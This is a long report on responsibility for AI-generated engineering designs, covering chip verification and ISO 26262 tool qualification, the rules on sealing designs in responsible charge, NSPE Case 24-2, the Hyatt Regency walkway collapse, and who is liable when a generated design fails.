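In December 2025, the start-up Quilter announced the largest recent example, a two-board Linux computer with 843 components that its software had laid out. VentureBeat reported that the computer started on the first attempt. Quilter estimates that only about 10 percent of first board versions work. The software completed about 98 percent of the wiring and broke no design rules. People spent 38.5 hours on the project, compared with the 428 hours that professional designers had quoted.

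It is also only one result, and the figures come from the company. The boards followed an existing reference design, so the software arranged the parts but did not choose the circuit. Quilter's list of remaining work includes long reliability tests, measurement of the margins on high-speed signals, and a comparison of many units. A computer can start and run programs even if one of its memory signals arrives barely in time, and a slightly different copy or a hot day may then cause errors. Thompson's circuit also worked perfectly on the one chip where it was tested, but that did not show it would work on others.

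### First-silicon success in the 2026 survey

In a survey that Siemens runs with the Wilson Research Group, only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4 percent in 2024 (Siemens, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 2026). First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version needed no respin.

Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 participants, but 284 of them work on FPGAs. The 5 percent therefore describes at most 320 people, or about 16 successes. Sampling error for such a figure would be only two or three percentage points, so chance in the 2026 sample is unlikely to explain the fall. The 2024 figure may be less reliable, because more participants skipped some questions that year.

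Comparisons with surveys before 2024 are less reliable because Siemens changed how it recruited participants. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief verification scientist, gave earlier figures of about 30 percent historically and 24 percent two years before the 2024 survey, as Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reported. Until 2022, Siemens recruited from industry lists, including the members of its own training site, Verification Academy. From 2024 it used a commercial sample provider. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution with exact comparisons across the change. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach, so they are the best pair to compare.

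The survey also asked about artificial intelligence. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 percent of the 604 participants reported using it in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent called it broadly integrated. The question covered older machine learning and optimization methods as well as language models, so the share using language models could be lower than 82.8 percent. The main uses were finding the causes of failures, writing tests and analysing how much of a design the tests cover.

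The survey does not show that AI caused the failures or that teams need AI to prevent them. Siemens says the survey does not establish a cause, and it first published figures on AI use in 2026, so there is no earlier level of use to compare. Many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which may also affect the result. Siemens sells verification software, so it has a commercial interest in the message that verification is getting harder, although the wording of the recurring questions has not changed.

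Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that a product can fail when hardware, software and power management interact, even if each block of the chip is correct and its formal properties hold. This explanation is plausible, though the data can't confirm it. Different teams often own those parts, so it matters who is responsible for the whole product.

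### Responsibility without a seal

A chip does not need a licensed engineer's seal. US states generally require a licence to offer engineering services to the public, but most have an industrial exemption for engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them. In California, section 6747 of the Business and Professions Code exempts industrial corporations and their employees for work related to the corporation's own products, except in civil engineering. A California chip company therefore needs a licensed engineer for the structure of its factory, but not for a brake controller it makes there.

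The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers, has long opposed the exemption. The strongest case against it comes from a gas accident in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts in September 2018. High-pressure gas entered low-pressure pipes, killing one person and damaging more than 100 buildings. The state exempted utilities, so no licensed engineer had sealed the plans for the pipe work. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended ending that exemption, and Massachusetts did so.

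The argument is weaker for chips. Hundreds of people may work on a large one, and probably none of them could honestly claim control over all of it, as the engineer of record does for a building. The manufacturer also controls the whole process, can test samples before selling any, and may have to pay for damage under product liability law.

Chip firms use an internal review before tape-out instead of an engineer's seal. Typically, the people in charge of logic, verification, layout and timing each confirm that their checks are complete and list the known faults and any rules they have waived. A senior manager then approves the manufacturing expense. The factory usually runs its own design rule check on the layout it receives, but it does not check whether the chip does what the customer wants.

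Safety-critical chips need more than this. Three standards cover most of them, and each requires more evidence as the possible harm increases.

| Standard | Covers | Grades, from least to most demanding | Who usually examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety systems in general, such as emergency shutdown in a factory | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | An independent assessor, often from a certification company |
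| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D | An assessor independent of the design team, and the customer |
| DO-254 | Electronic hardware in aircraft | Level E to level A | The aviation authority or its delegates |

Under ISO 26262, the assessor for an ASIL D product may work for the company that designed it, but must be independent of the design department in management, resources and release authority. Carmakers usually require compliance with the standard in their contracts. The firm as a whole is responsible for the product, but its records show who approved what and on what evidence.

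### Classifying a design tool under ISO 26262

These standards also cover the software that engineers use, since a faulty tool can put a fault into the product. ISO 26262 classifies a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and by how confident the team can be that it would prevent or catch such an error. These two factors determine the tool confidence level (TCL), of which TCL3 is the strictest.

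| Could an error affect the product? | High confidence of catching it | Medium confidence | Low or unknown confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Yes | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Suppose a language model writes the RTL code for a brake controller. The specification requires the chip to store a check bit with each sensor reading, compare the two when it reads them back, and switch to a safe state if they disagree. The model's code stores the bit but never compares it with the reading. The chip will pass ordinary tests, because the comparison matters only when the memory is faulty.

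The error could reach the product. If the only tests came from the same model, the team has little reason to expect them to catch it, since the model may have omitted the requirement both times. The tool is therefore TCL3.

At TCL3, the team has to qualify the tool. For ASIL D products, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends either validating the tool against its requirements or using one developed under a safety standard. It gives a weaker recommendation to relying on a good record of past use. Both preferred methods suit a compiler or a timing analyser much better than a general-purpose language model, which has no precise specification of the correct output for every prompt.

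Validation is harder still because the same prompt can produce different code on different days, so a successful test does not guarantee that the next answer will be correct. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model makes a certain type of error less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team would need about 3,000 independent attempts without that error. The result would apply only to similar prompts and to the model version and settings the team tested, so it may no longer hold if the supplier updates the model.

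The easier route is to improve the chance of catching errors. In the brake example, an engineer who has not seen the code could write tests from the specification that deliberately corrupt the stored readings and check that the chip reaches the safe state. A solver could also try to prove that every mismatch leads to that state. If the team can show high confidence in catching every type of error it can foresee, the language model drops to TCL1 and needs no qualification.

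The varying output then matters much less, because the team verifies the one file it will manufacture. The team should save that file with the model version, prompt and settings, and repeat the checks whenever it generates a new one. Human engineers would not write identical code twice either, and the standard deals with that by requiring reviews and tests of their code.

This shifts the burden to the checking tools, which need their own classifications. A simulator cannot insert a fault into the chip, but it can miss one. A team would have to consider malfunctions such as the false pass in which Yosys discarded the assertions and reported success on a faulty circuit.

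IEC 61508 puts software tools whose output contributes to the executable program in its strictest class, T3, and requires an assessment of how far the project relies on them. DO-254 lets a firm skip qualifying a tool if someone independently assesses the tool's output. It predates language models by two decades, so it doesn't settle whether a second model would count as independent. A model that writes both a circuit and its tests can repeat the same misreading in both, so an assessor would have good reason to reject at least the use of one model for both tasks.

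## What a licensed engineer must do before sealing a generated design

A chip firm can approve its own design, but larger buildings in the United States generally need a licensed engineer's seal. An engineer may seal a design only after being in responsible charge of the work, meaning they had the legally required degree of control over it. Most of the rules on responsible charge are older than generative tools, and they differ on whether an engineer can take charge of a design that is already finished, which is what these tools now deliver.

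### Two definitions of responsible charge

California's *Professional Engineers Act*, in the state licensing board's edition (BPELSG, 2025), defines responsible charge as independent control and direction of the investigation or design, through "initiative, skill, and independent judgment". *Responsible Charge*, a binding regulation in the California Code of Regulations, gives a test for that control. The engineer must be able to answer questions from other licensed engineers competent in the same field, on matters such as the design criteria, methods of analysis, choice of materials and cost of alternatives. The answers must show that the engineer made the important decisions, or "reviewed and approved" them, and knew enough about the project to do so.

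The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) asks for more than California's regulation does. Under NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, the engineer takes an active part from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions personally or supervises the people who make them. Reviewing documents that someone else prepared, without involvement in the design, is not enough. NSPE is a professional society and cannot take away a licence, so its statement is influential advice, whereas California's regulation is law.

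Suppose an engineer gives an agent the brief for a six-storey steel office building one evening, and the next morning the agent returns drawings and calculations for 600 members and 1,000 connections. Neither text mentions AI, but their wording suggests the following results.

| What the engineer does | California | NSPE |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the loads and the structural system, reviews the agent's options along the way, and checks the result | Probably in responsible charge | Probably in responsible charge |
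| Receives the finished frame, analyses it independently, and can defend every important decision | Probably in responsible charge | Not in responsible charge |
| Receives the finished frame and reads through the drawings | Not in responsible charge | Not in responsible charge |

The two versions differ only in the middle row. A board can apply California's test by asking questions, which is an advantage. An engineer passes if they can explain why the bracing is at the ends of the building and what would happen if it were in the middle, regardless of when they came to understand the design, but fails if their answer is that the software put it there.

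NSPE's version guards against an engineer sealing a finished frame without knowing which alternatives the agent rejected, or whether it considered a layout that would survive the loss of a column. But its wording is easier to satisfy on paper, because an engineer who wrote the prompt could claim involvement from the conception of the project. California's result is also uncertain, because a strict board could hold that an engineer who first saw the design when it was complete had not given the direction the statute requires.

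California's regulation lets a successor engineer assume responsible charge of existing work if the original engineer is unavailable or the project adapts an earlier design to a new site. The successor needs the same control and ability to answer questions as an engineer who had been there from the start. This is the closest existing rule to adopting a generated design, but the original engineer usually remains responsible for the earlier work, whereas a generated frame may have no earlier engineer.

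Florida's rule also allows review and approval, but the Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions* requires the engineer of record to review proposed decisions before they are implemented and to consider alternatives. It is unclear whether a decision is implemented when the software draws it or when the contractor builds it. On the first reading, reviewing the frame in the morning would be too late. On either reading, the engineer has to look at more than the one design that the agent delivered.

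### NSPE Case 24-2

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Case 24-2 of NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, deals with an anonymous engineer who sealed AI-generated work. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review such work had recently retired. Engineer A drafted the report with AI software and produced the plans with an unfamiliar AI drafting tool that was new to the market.

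Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but found it otherwise satisfactory. The client also noticed that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required, and told Engineer A to revise them.

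The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical. The checking was good enough, but Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had not cited the necessary technical sources.
2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Sealing them without having maintained responsible charge was.
3. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it. Engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

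The third conclusion conflicts with the discussion, where the board wrote that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the section of NSPE's code on giving credit for engineering work. A few lines later, the board described disclosure as a best practice. An engineer who reads only the conclusions will think that disclosure is optional, though the discussion could reasonably be read as requiring it. Disclosing is safer, takes little effort, and may prompt the client to look harder at the plans.

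The board was also less strict about the report than its definition of responsible charge would suggest. Under that definition, which the board quoted and applied to the plans, reviewing work after it has been prepared is not enough. But the AI software had also written the report before Engineer A reviewed it, and the board accepted that the report was under Engineer A's direction and control because the review was thorough. Engineer A had gathered the information and refined the prompts for the report, and had entered the information and adjusted the output for the plans. The main difference was how carefully Engineer A checked the work, so in practice the board's test came close to California's.

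The reasoning on privacy is weaker. The board treated putting information into an "open-source" tool as much the same as making it public, but privacy depends on where the data goes. Open-source software can run on a firm's own computer without sending anything out, while a closed commercial service may store whatever the engineer types.

The board compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and limits for the task, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it. The board also drew on an earlier case about a CD-ROM advertised as letting people with no design experience design a highway by clicking on a window. In that case, it had objected to engineers offering services they were not competent to provide. Engineer A was competent, so Engineer A's case is a warning for experienced engineers, who may trust a tool because they feel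 able to spot its mistakes.

### What the licensing boards require and what they advise

State boards license engineers and can revoke their licences. The boards' national organisation, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. In it, NCEES asks engineers to check AI output independently before using it, to document methods, data sources and assumptions, and to work only within their competence. NCEES also urges the state boards to write rules or guidelines.

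In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees. The covering letter, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), explains that the state has not adopted the statement into law or rule. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as one more software tool and concludes that the existing rules are adequate. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) gives the most detailed guidance. In Florida, the board's executive director reminded engineers in a newsletter article, *Regulation in the AI Era* (Raybon, 2025), that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take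 responsibility for the work.

| | Checking | Records | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES statement, also sent out by Idaho | Independent checks before use | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Advice |
| Texas | Review output for completeness, accuracy and accepted engineering principles | Not mentioned | Advice that cites binding rules |
| North Carolina | Review work in progress and the final product, and be able to reproduce the output without AI | Calculations, drawings, data inputs and outputs, validation procedures | Guidelines that cite binding rules |
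| Florida | Review decisions before implementation and consider alternatives | Not mentioned in the newsletter or the definition | Binding definition, not specific to AI |

There is little disagreement about competence. Texas and North Carolina both tell engineers not to use AI on a project unless they already have the education or experience for it. A bridge engineer may therefore use an agent to design a bridge faster, but not to start designing hospitals. Texas also tells engineers to find out how the software uses and stores client data, which is a better test than the open-source label in Case 24-2.

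The parts that mention AI are so far advice, while the older rules on sealing are binding. To discipline someone, the North Carolina board would have to show a breach of its rule on seals, but the guidelines still matter because engineers can learn from them how the board reads that rule. Under that rule, the engineer must be able to change or reject the design both during its development and when it is finished. An engineer who first sees the office frame in the morning has had no work in progress to review, so North Carolina law is probably closer to NSPE's version than to California's.

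Until May 2024, engineers in North Carolina could be in responsible charge only of their own employees' work (Tripp, 2024, *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*). The board then amended that part of the rule to widen the group of people whose work an engineer may supervise, so an engineer's control over the work now matters more than who employs the person doing it. For AI agents, which are not people, the guidelines require control over the input data.

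North Carolina's requirement to reproduce the output is the hardest to interpret. An engineer can reproduce the 8-metre beam with one line of arithmetic. For the six-storey frame, an engineer could build a separate analysis model and confirm that the members are strong enough, but would almost certainly not arrive at the same 600 member sizes, and even the agent might not produce them twice. The sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to do the same job by ordinary means and confirm that the result is adequate. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out most generated designs more complicated than a beam.

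### England and Canada

In England, a structural design does not need a licensed engineer's seal. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022, which created a Building Safety Regulator. The regulator must approve the design of a residential building of at least 18 metres or seven storeys before construction starts. Regulations under the Act, which also cover ordinary building work, require designers to have the necessary skills, knowledge and experience, and to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building built to their design would comply with the building regulations. A principal designer must plan, manage and monitor all the design work.

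These duties are the same whether or not a firm uses an agent to produce the design. The practical difference from the American system is that they can fall on a company. An American board can ask one named person to explain the bracing, while the English regulator examines whether the firm was competent and had a proper process. The English approach probably suits AI-assisted work by large teams better, but it makes it easier for each person to assume that someone else has checked the design.

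The Institution of Structural Engineers, the British professional body, reviewed more than 900 reports to CROSS, a confidential scheme for reporting safety concerns about structures (Lockhart, 2026, *Digital reflections*). Digital technology played a part in 43 percent: 22 percent involved calculation errors, 13 percent building models and 8 percent monitoring. The calculation errors often came from inconsistent calculations and assumptions. People choose what to report, so these figures are not failure rates, and few of the cases are likely to involve generative AI. But they indicate that engineers were having trouble checking computer output before agents began to produce more of it. The Institution has responded with guidance on using digital tools reliably and a database that explains what each tool does.

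The professional body for British engineers who design heating, ventilation and lighting also published a statement on AI's opportunities, risks and safeguards in November 2026, according to Traviss (2026) in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*.

Canada's system is closer to the American one, with provincial regulators that license individual engineers. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, treats AI as already part of professional practice and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate use.

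### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Engineers have long sealed designs that include parts designed by others. A structural engineer may leave the design of the connections between steel members to the fabricator, the company that cuts and welds the steel. This is called delegated design. Its best-known failure is the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on 17 July 1981, which killed 114 people.

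The walkways hung one above the other in the hotel lobby, at the second and fourth floors. In the original drawings, six long steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, so the rods carried both walkways, but the fourth-floor beams carried only the fourth-floor walkway. The fabricator, Havens Steel, found this design awkward to make and proposed two sets of shorter rods. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor beams.

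With the new arrangement, the fourth-floor connections had to carry both walkways. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) found that this roughly doubled the load, and that the original connection was also too weak. The table converts the Bureau's percentages to one scale, where 100 is the strength the city's building code required of a connection carrying one walkway.

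| Fourth-floor connection | Original rods | Rods as built |
|---|---|---|
| Strength required by the code | 100 | 200 |
| Approximate actual strength | 60 | 60 |
| Approximate load at the time of the collapse | 31 | 62 |

The original design did not meet the building code, but it would have held the crowd that evening. The structure as built could carry little more than its own weight from the day it was finished.

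The main question in the disciplinary case was who had checked the connection. Judge Smith (1988) wrote in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* that the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, expected the fabricator, Havens, to design it. Duncan's drawings did not make this clear, and Havens took the connection on them to be the engineer's finished design, so no one designed it. When a technician at the engineering firm asked about the change from one rod to two, Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". He approved Havens's drawings without calculating the new load. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, sealed the structural drawings without reviewing them or making sure that anyone else had.

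The firm also missed a second chance after part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid the engineers an extra fee to check the design of the whole lobby, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The engineers checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

The Missouri board revoked Duncan's and Gillum's engineering licences and their firm's certificate, and the appeal court upheld the decision. The two engineers had argued that engineers customarily relied on fabricators to design connections. The court held that custom could not override the statute, under which a seal made the engineer responsible for the whole project unless a sealed statement excluded part of it. The judges thought it "inconceivable" that the legislature had meant to relieve licensed engineers of responsibility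 for decisions by unlicensed people. The same reasoning would very probably apply to decisions made by software.

An AI agent might split a long rod that is hard to make into shorter ones, and the revised drawing would look almost identical. To catch any change in how the load is carried, an engineer has to retrace the load path after every revision, even one that seems to concern only manufacturing.

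According to Construction Canada's *Engineering Associations have Processes for Delegated Design*, a Canadian engineer who delegates work but remains liable for it must supervise, take part in the engineering decisions, answer questions and document the reviews. When the work goes to a specialist firm, an engineer there can ask those questions. An AI agent may ask some too, but if it doesn't notice that something is unclear, it will guess.

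### Discipline so far

As of December 2026, no licensing board appears to have published a decision disciplining an engineer over an AI-assisted design, but lawyers have been disciplined over AI-assisted work. *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026) suspended a lawyer from practice before the US immigration courts for six months. A federal appeals court had already suspended him over AI-invented material in a brief and false statements about how it got there.

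The contrast probably has more to do with detection than with behaviour. A judge can discover in minutes that a cited case does not exist, but a weak connection can go unnoticed in a building for decades, and boards depend heavily on complaints. Raybon's newsletter reports that Florida's board processed 192 complaints about engineering practice in the year to June 2025, issued 17 final orders, suspended two licences and revoked none. Engineers renewed 41,603 licences that year. Discipline is also slow. The Missouri board filed its complaint over the Hyatt collapse in February 1984, two and a half years afterwards, and the appeal court ruled in 1988.

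Licensing boards can use existing rules to discipline an engineer who seals a deficient AI-generated design. In June 2024, Florida reprimanded an engineer for negligence for sealing materially deficient documents for a house, according to FBPE's *Final Order*. The penalty was a $1,000 fine, $2,654.90 in costs and an ethics course. The order does not mention AI, but the same charge would fit an engineer who sealed a deficient design from an AI agent. A board can also act before a structure fails. The court in the Hyatt case held that the engineers were subject to discipline once their design was in the building with their approval, whether or not it later collapsed.

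The National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) said in 2025 that no regulations specifically addressed engineers' use of AI, and that it expected lawsuits over unsafe designs. How negligence and insurance work in such cases is a separate question from whether an engineer keeps a licence.

### What 21 interviews found

The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026) is the most complete recent account of how engineering firms see the problem. The institute, part of a trade association called the American Council of Engineering Companies, interviewed 21 people from six groups: engineering firms, public owners of infrastructure, technology suppliers, AI consultants, insurance and legal specialists, and licensing authorities.

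People in every group said the engineer remains responsible for the work. One public owner was not much interested in whether firms used AI, saying, "I care whether the answer is right." The licensing participants thought that reviewing the final documents was not enough and that engineers needed to be meaningfully involved throughout, which is also NSPE's view. The legal and insurance participants thought the danger was engineers relying on AI output without reviewing it.

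Participants were less demanding than North Carolina about records. They generally did not want firms to document every exchange with an AI tool, and thought it more useful to record why the engineer accepted or rejected an assumption. For the office frame, this might be a page explaining the choice of bracing, the edition of the code and the loads, with the independent analysis attached. A complete log of the agent's work could run to thousands of pages, but it would help establish later whether the engineer or the agent had left out a load. The log costs little to store, so a firm could reasonably keep it along with the engineer's explanation.

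Some participants also said that engineers may face pressure to use AI tools for checking designs as these tools become common, because someone may ask after a failure why the engineer did not use one.

The institute acknowledges that it chose participants for their experience with AI, did not try to measure how common their views were, and used AI tools to help analyse the findings and draft the text. With 21 people in six groups, at least one group must have had three members or fewer. The participants' broad agreement is also less informative than it looks, because existing law already makes the engineer responsible. The interviews could not test whether the reviews everyone recommended would catch errors, and the institute expects errors to become subtler as the tools improve.

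### Whether one person can review machine-scale output

Raybon asked in a newsletter whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm produced. One reason for doubt is the time required. Spending only three minutes on each of the 600 members and 1,000 connections in the office frame would take 80 hours, or two working weeks, and by then the agent could have produced ten more versions. Checking a sample doesn't solve this, because an engineer who checks 100 of the 1,000 connections at random has a 90 percent chance of missing a single faulty one.

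The comparison with interns, which both NSPE and NCSEA make, has limits. An intern works slowly enough for a supervisor to follow and usually knows which parts were difficult. A senior engineer learns over months what a particular intern gets wrong. An agent can produce complete, tidy calculations even if it misinterpreted the brief, and the next version of the model may make different mistakes.

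Sealing engineers have never checked everything themselves. They have supervised teams for generations, and for decades they have relied on programs that calculate thousands of results for hundreds of load cases. They check decisions more closely than numbers. A six-storey frame involves perhaps a few dozen important decisions, such as the loads, the layout of the bracing and how the floors transfer sideways forces to the bracing. An engineer can examine those in a few days and use ordinary software to repeat the arithmetic.

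Conventional frames are repetitive. If a frame's 600 members and 1,000 connections come in 40 types, the engineer can spend half an hour checking the worst case of each type and finish in 20 hours. But the engineer must find the worst cases independently. On the Sleipner platform, the software selected which places to check and never selected the walls that failed.

The Hyatt connection supports this kind of review. It was one detail in a 40-storey hotel, so a random sample would probably have missed it. But an engineer who looked for connections with nothing else to carry their load if they failed would have quickly found the six rods on the fourth floor. The firm's own procedures already required a detailed check of such connections. Duncan and Gillum had the time and were paid to look, so the volume of work does not explain why they missed it.

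The optimistic argument depends on a design repeating the same parts, and generative tools can remove that repetition. An optimizer that saves steel by giving every member its own size turns 40 types into hundreds. The engineer can prevent this by limiting the number of sizes and connection types in the brief, though this makes the frame somewhat heavier. Setting these limits also involves the engineer from the start of the design, as NSPE's definition requires.

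One engineer can probably review a generated building properly, but not as fast as an agent can generate one. If each version takes 20 hours to review, an engineer could review two a week, even if the agent delivers a new one every night. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors engineers catch under these conditions, but an engineer can at least refuse to seal versions that nobody has had time to read.

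## Who pays when a generated design fails

A licensing board can revoke an engineer's licence, but it cannot compensate an injured person. Compensation comes from lawsuits, settlements and insurance.

Suppose an agent designs the 8-metre beam and checks its strength against loads without safety factors. The cover page lists the correct factors, so the engineer doesn't notice the omission and seals the design. Two years after the building opens, a tenant fills the office floor with boxes of files. The beam bends permanently, and part of the ceiling below falls and seriously injures a visitor. In the United States, the visitor could sue any of the parties below, though the details vary by state.

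| Defendant | What the visitor usually has to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The design fell below the standard of care and this caused the injury | The engineer will blame the overloaded floor |
| Engineering firm | Its employee was negligent while doing the job | The same |
| Builder | The builder departed from the drawings, or followed drawings with an obvious defect | The error is in the calculations, which builders don't normally check |
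| Software vendor | The vendor was careless, or the software was a defective product | The vendor will say the engineer should have checked |
| City that approved the design | The city owed a duty to this visitor and not only to the public | Most states protect cities from such claims |
| Owner or tenant | It failed to take reasonable care to keep the building safe | The owner may not have known the floor's limit |

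### Proving that the engineer caused the injury

Most US claims over a faulty design are for negligence. A visitor who sues has to prove that the engineer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Engineers generally owe this duty to foreseeable users of the building, even without a contract.

The engineer breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care. NSPE's *The Never-Never Land of Professional Liability Insurance* (2026), a column by the insurance broker Karen Erger, defines that standard as the skill, care and knowledge that a professional in the same discipline would ordinarily use in similar circumstances, at the same time and place. The law does not require a perfect design. Courts usually rely on other engineers to testify about what a careful engineer would have done, and here almost any structural engineer would say that this kind of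 strength check needs the factors. In many states, breaking a safety law without an excuse is negligence in itself, and in others it is evidence of negligence.

Causation is harder to prove, because a beam that violates the code can still carry its normal load. This beam has a nominal strength of 267 kNm, which it reaches at a total load of 33.4 kN per metre. The dead load is 10 kN per metre, so the floor's contents would have to weigh 23.4 kN per metre to reach that total, 56 percent more than the 15 kN per metre in the design. A beam that just passed the correct check would have a nominal strength of 320 kNm and could carry contents of 30 kN per metre.

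| Weight of the floor's contents (kN per metre) | Beam as built | Beam that just meets the code | Likely cause of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 23.4 | Holds | Holds | Something else, such as weak steel or missing bracing |
| 23.4 to 30 | Fails | Holds | The missing safety factors, together with the overload |
| Above 30 | Fails | Fails | The overload alone |

If the beams are 6 metres apart, 23.4 kN per metre is about the weight of half a metre of tightly stacked paper across the whole floor. The engineer will argue that the tenant should never have put the paper there. The visitor can reply that safety factors exist partly to cover such overloads. But the visitor's lawyers would need to find out how many boxes were on the floor, and should do so before anyone clears it.

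A jury can divide the blame between the engineer and the tenant. In some states, each defendant then pays only its own share. In others, the visitor may collect the full amount from one defendant, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. This makes a well-insured defendant an attractive target.

The firm is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a claim against the engineer is normally also a claim against the firm. Nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, conclude that the firm must remain responsible for errors in the documents that its engineer of record seals, even as software does more of the design.

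### Could using AI, or not using it, be negligent?

Using an agent is unlikely to be a breach in itself. The engineer in this example was negligent because they sealed a calculation without the factors, and sealing the same calculation from a junior colleague would have been just as negligent. The choice of tool matters more if the engineer knew it was unreliable for the task, or used it for a type of structure they could not have designed without it.

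A firm's own rules can also become evidence. Kassabian and Lim suggest requiring staff to independently test, verify and validate AI output until it becomes their own work. If a firm adopts such a rule and its engineer ignores it, the visitor's lawyers will show the rule to the jury. A written policy doesn't set the legal standard, though, and a firm without one is hardly better off.

Kassabian and Lim also ask when not using AI will become unethical or illegal. They compare this to the argument about self-driving cars that people should have to use a technology once it is demonstrably better than most people at a task. They suggest that software could check very large volumes of output better than tired engineers can, or at least show people where to concentrate.

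Courts have made similar arguments about older technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a gale because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most other tug owners did not supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Courts normally give much more weight to customary practice when the defendant is a professional. An exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The test was inexpensive, harmless and reliable.

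Language-model reviewers do not yet meet that description, since they can miss errors and raise many false alarms. A conventional program that compares the factors on the cover page with those in the calculation comes much closer. Within a few years, a court could plausibly decide that a careful engineer would have run such a program. The court would have to judge the engineer by the tools and practice at the time of the design, not the trial.

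### Claims against the builder, the owner and the city

A builder who follows a professional's drawings is generally not liable for faults in them unless a fault is so obvious that a competent builder would have refused to proceed. An undersized beam rarely looks wrong on a drawing. The visitor would have a better claim against the builder if the builder had used a lighter section than the drawings specified or left out the bracing.

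Owners are easier to sue because they control the building. After the Hyatt Regency collapse, victims and their families received at least $140 million in settlements and judgments, much of it from the hotel's owner. The owner can then try to recover the money from the engineering firm, under the contract or for negligence.

A claim against the city will probably fail. Under the public duty doctrine, officials who review plans owe their duty to the public as a whole, so an individual cannot sue over a careless review. Washington's Supreme Court applied the doctrine to building permits and inspections in *Taylor v. Stevens County* (1988). Exceptions exist, such as when an official knew of a dangerous violation and failed to act. A few states, including Wisconsin, have rejected the doctrine.

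### Vendor disclaimers and the Mortenson case

After paying the visitor, the engineering firm may try to recover some of the money from the agent's vendor. Kassabian and Lim expect vendors to have "rock-solid" terms of use that disclaim all liability for the output and leave the user to verify it. The best-known construction case on such terms is *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation*, which the Supreme Court of Washington decided in 2000.

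Mortenson, a national building contractor, had used Timberline's bidding software since at least 1990. In 1993 it ordered eight copies of a new version, and in December it used the program to bid for work on a Seattle hospital. On the day of the bid, the program displayed "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won the job, then found that it had bid about $1.95 million less than intended. ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* gives the total as $70 million, so the error was less than 3 percent and easy to overlook.

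Mortenson sued, and an internal Timberline memo from that May came to light. It described a bug that appeared only under four conditions and concluded that the bug did not seem to be a major problem. Timberline had sent a corrected version to some other customers who had encountered the bug.

The licence limited Timberline's liability to the fee that Mortenson had paid for the software. Mortenson said it had never seen the licence, which was on the disk pouches and inside the manuals, but the court held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the program. The court also held that the cap was not unconscionable, that is, not so unfair that a court should refuse to enforce it. Mortenson was an experienced business, the terms were in capital letters, and a defect discovered after the sale did not make an ordinary cap unfair.

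Justice Sanders dissented. He thought that the parties had made their contract when the dealer signed Mortenson's purchase order, which contained no cap, and that the licence was only a proposal to change it. He would have sent the case back for a decision on whether Mortenson had agreed to the change. His argument is weaker for current online software, because customers usually have to accept the terms before they first use it.

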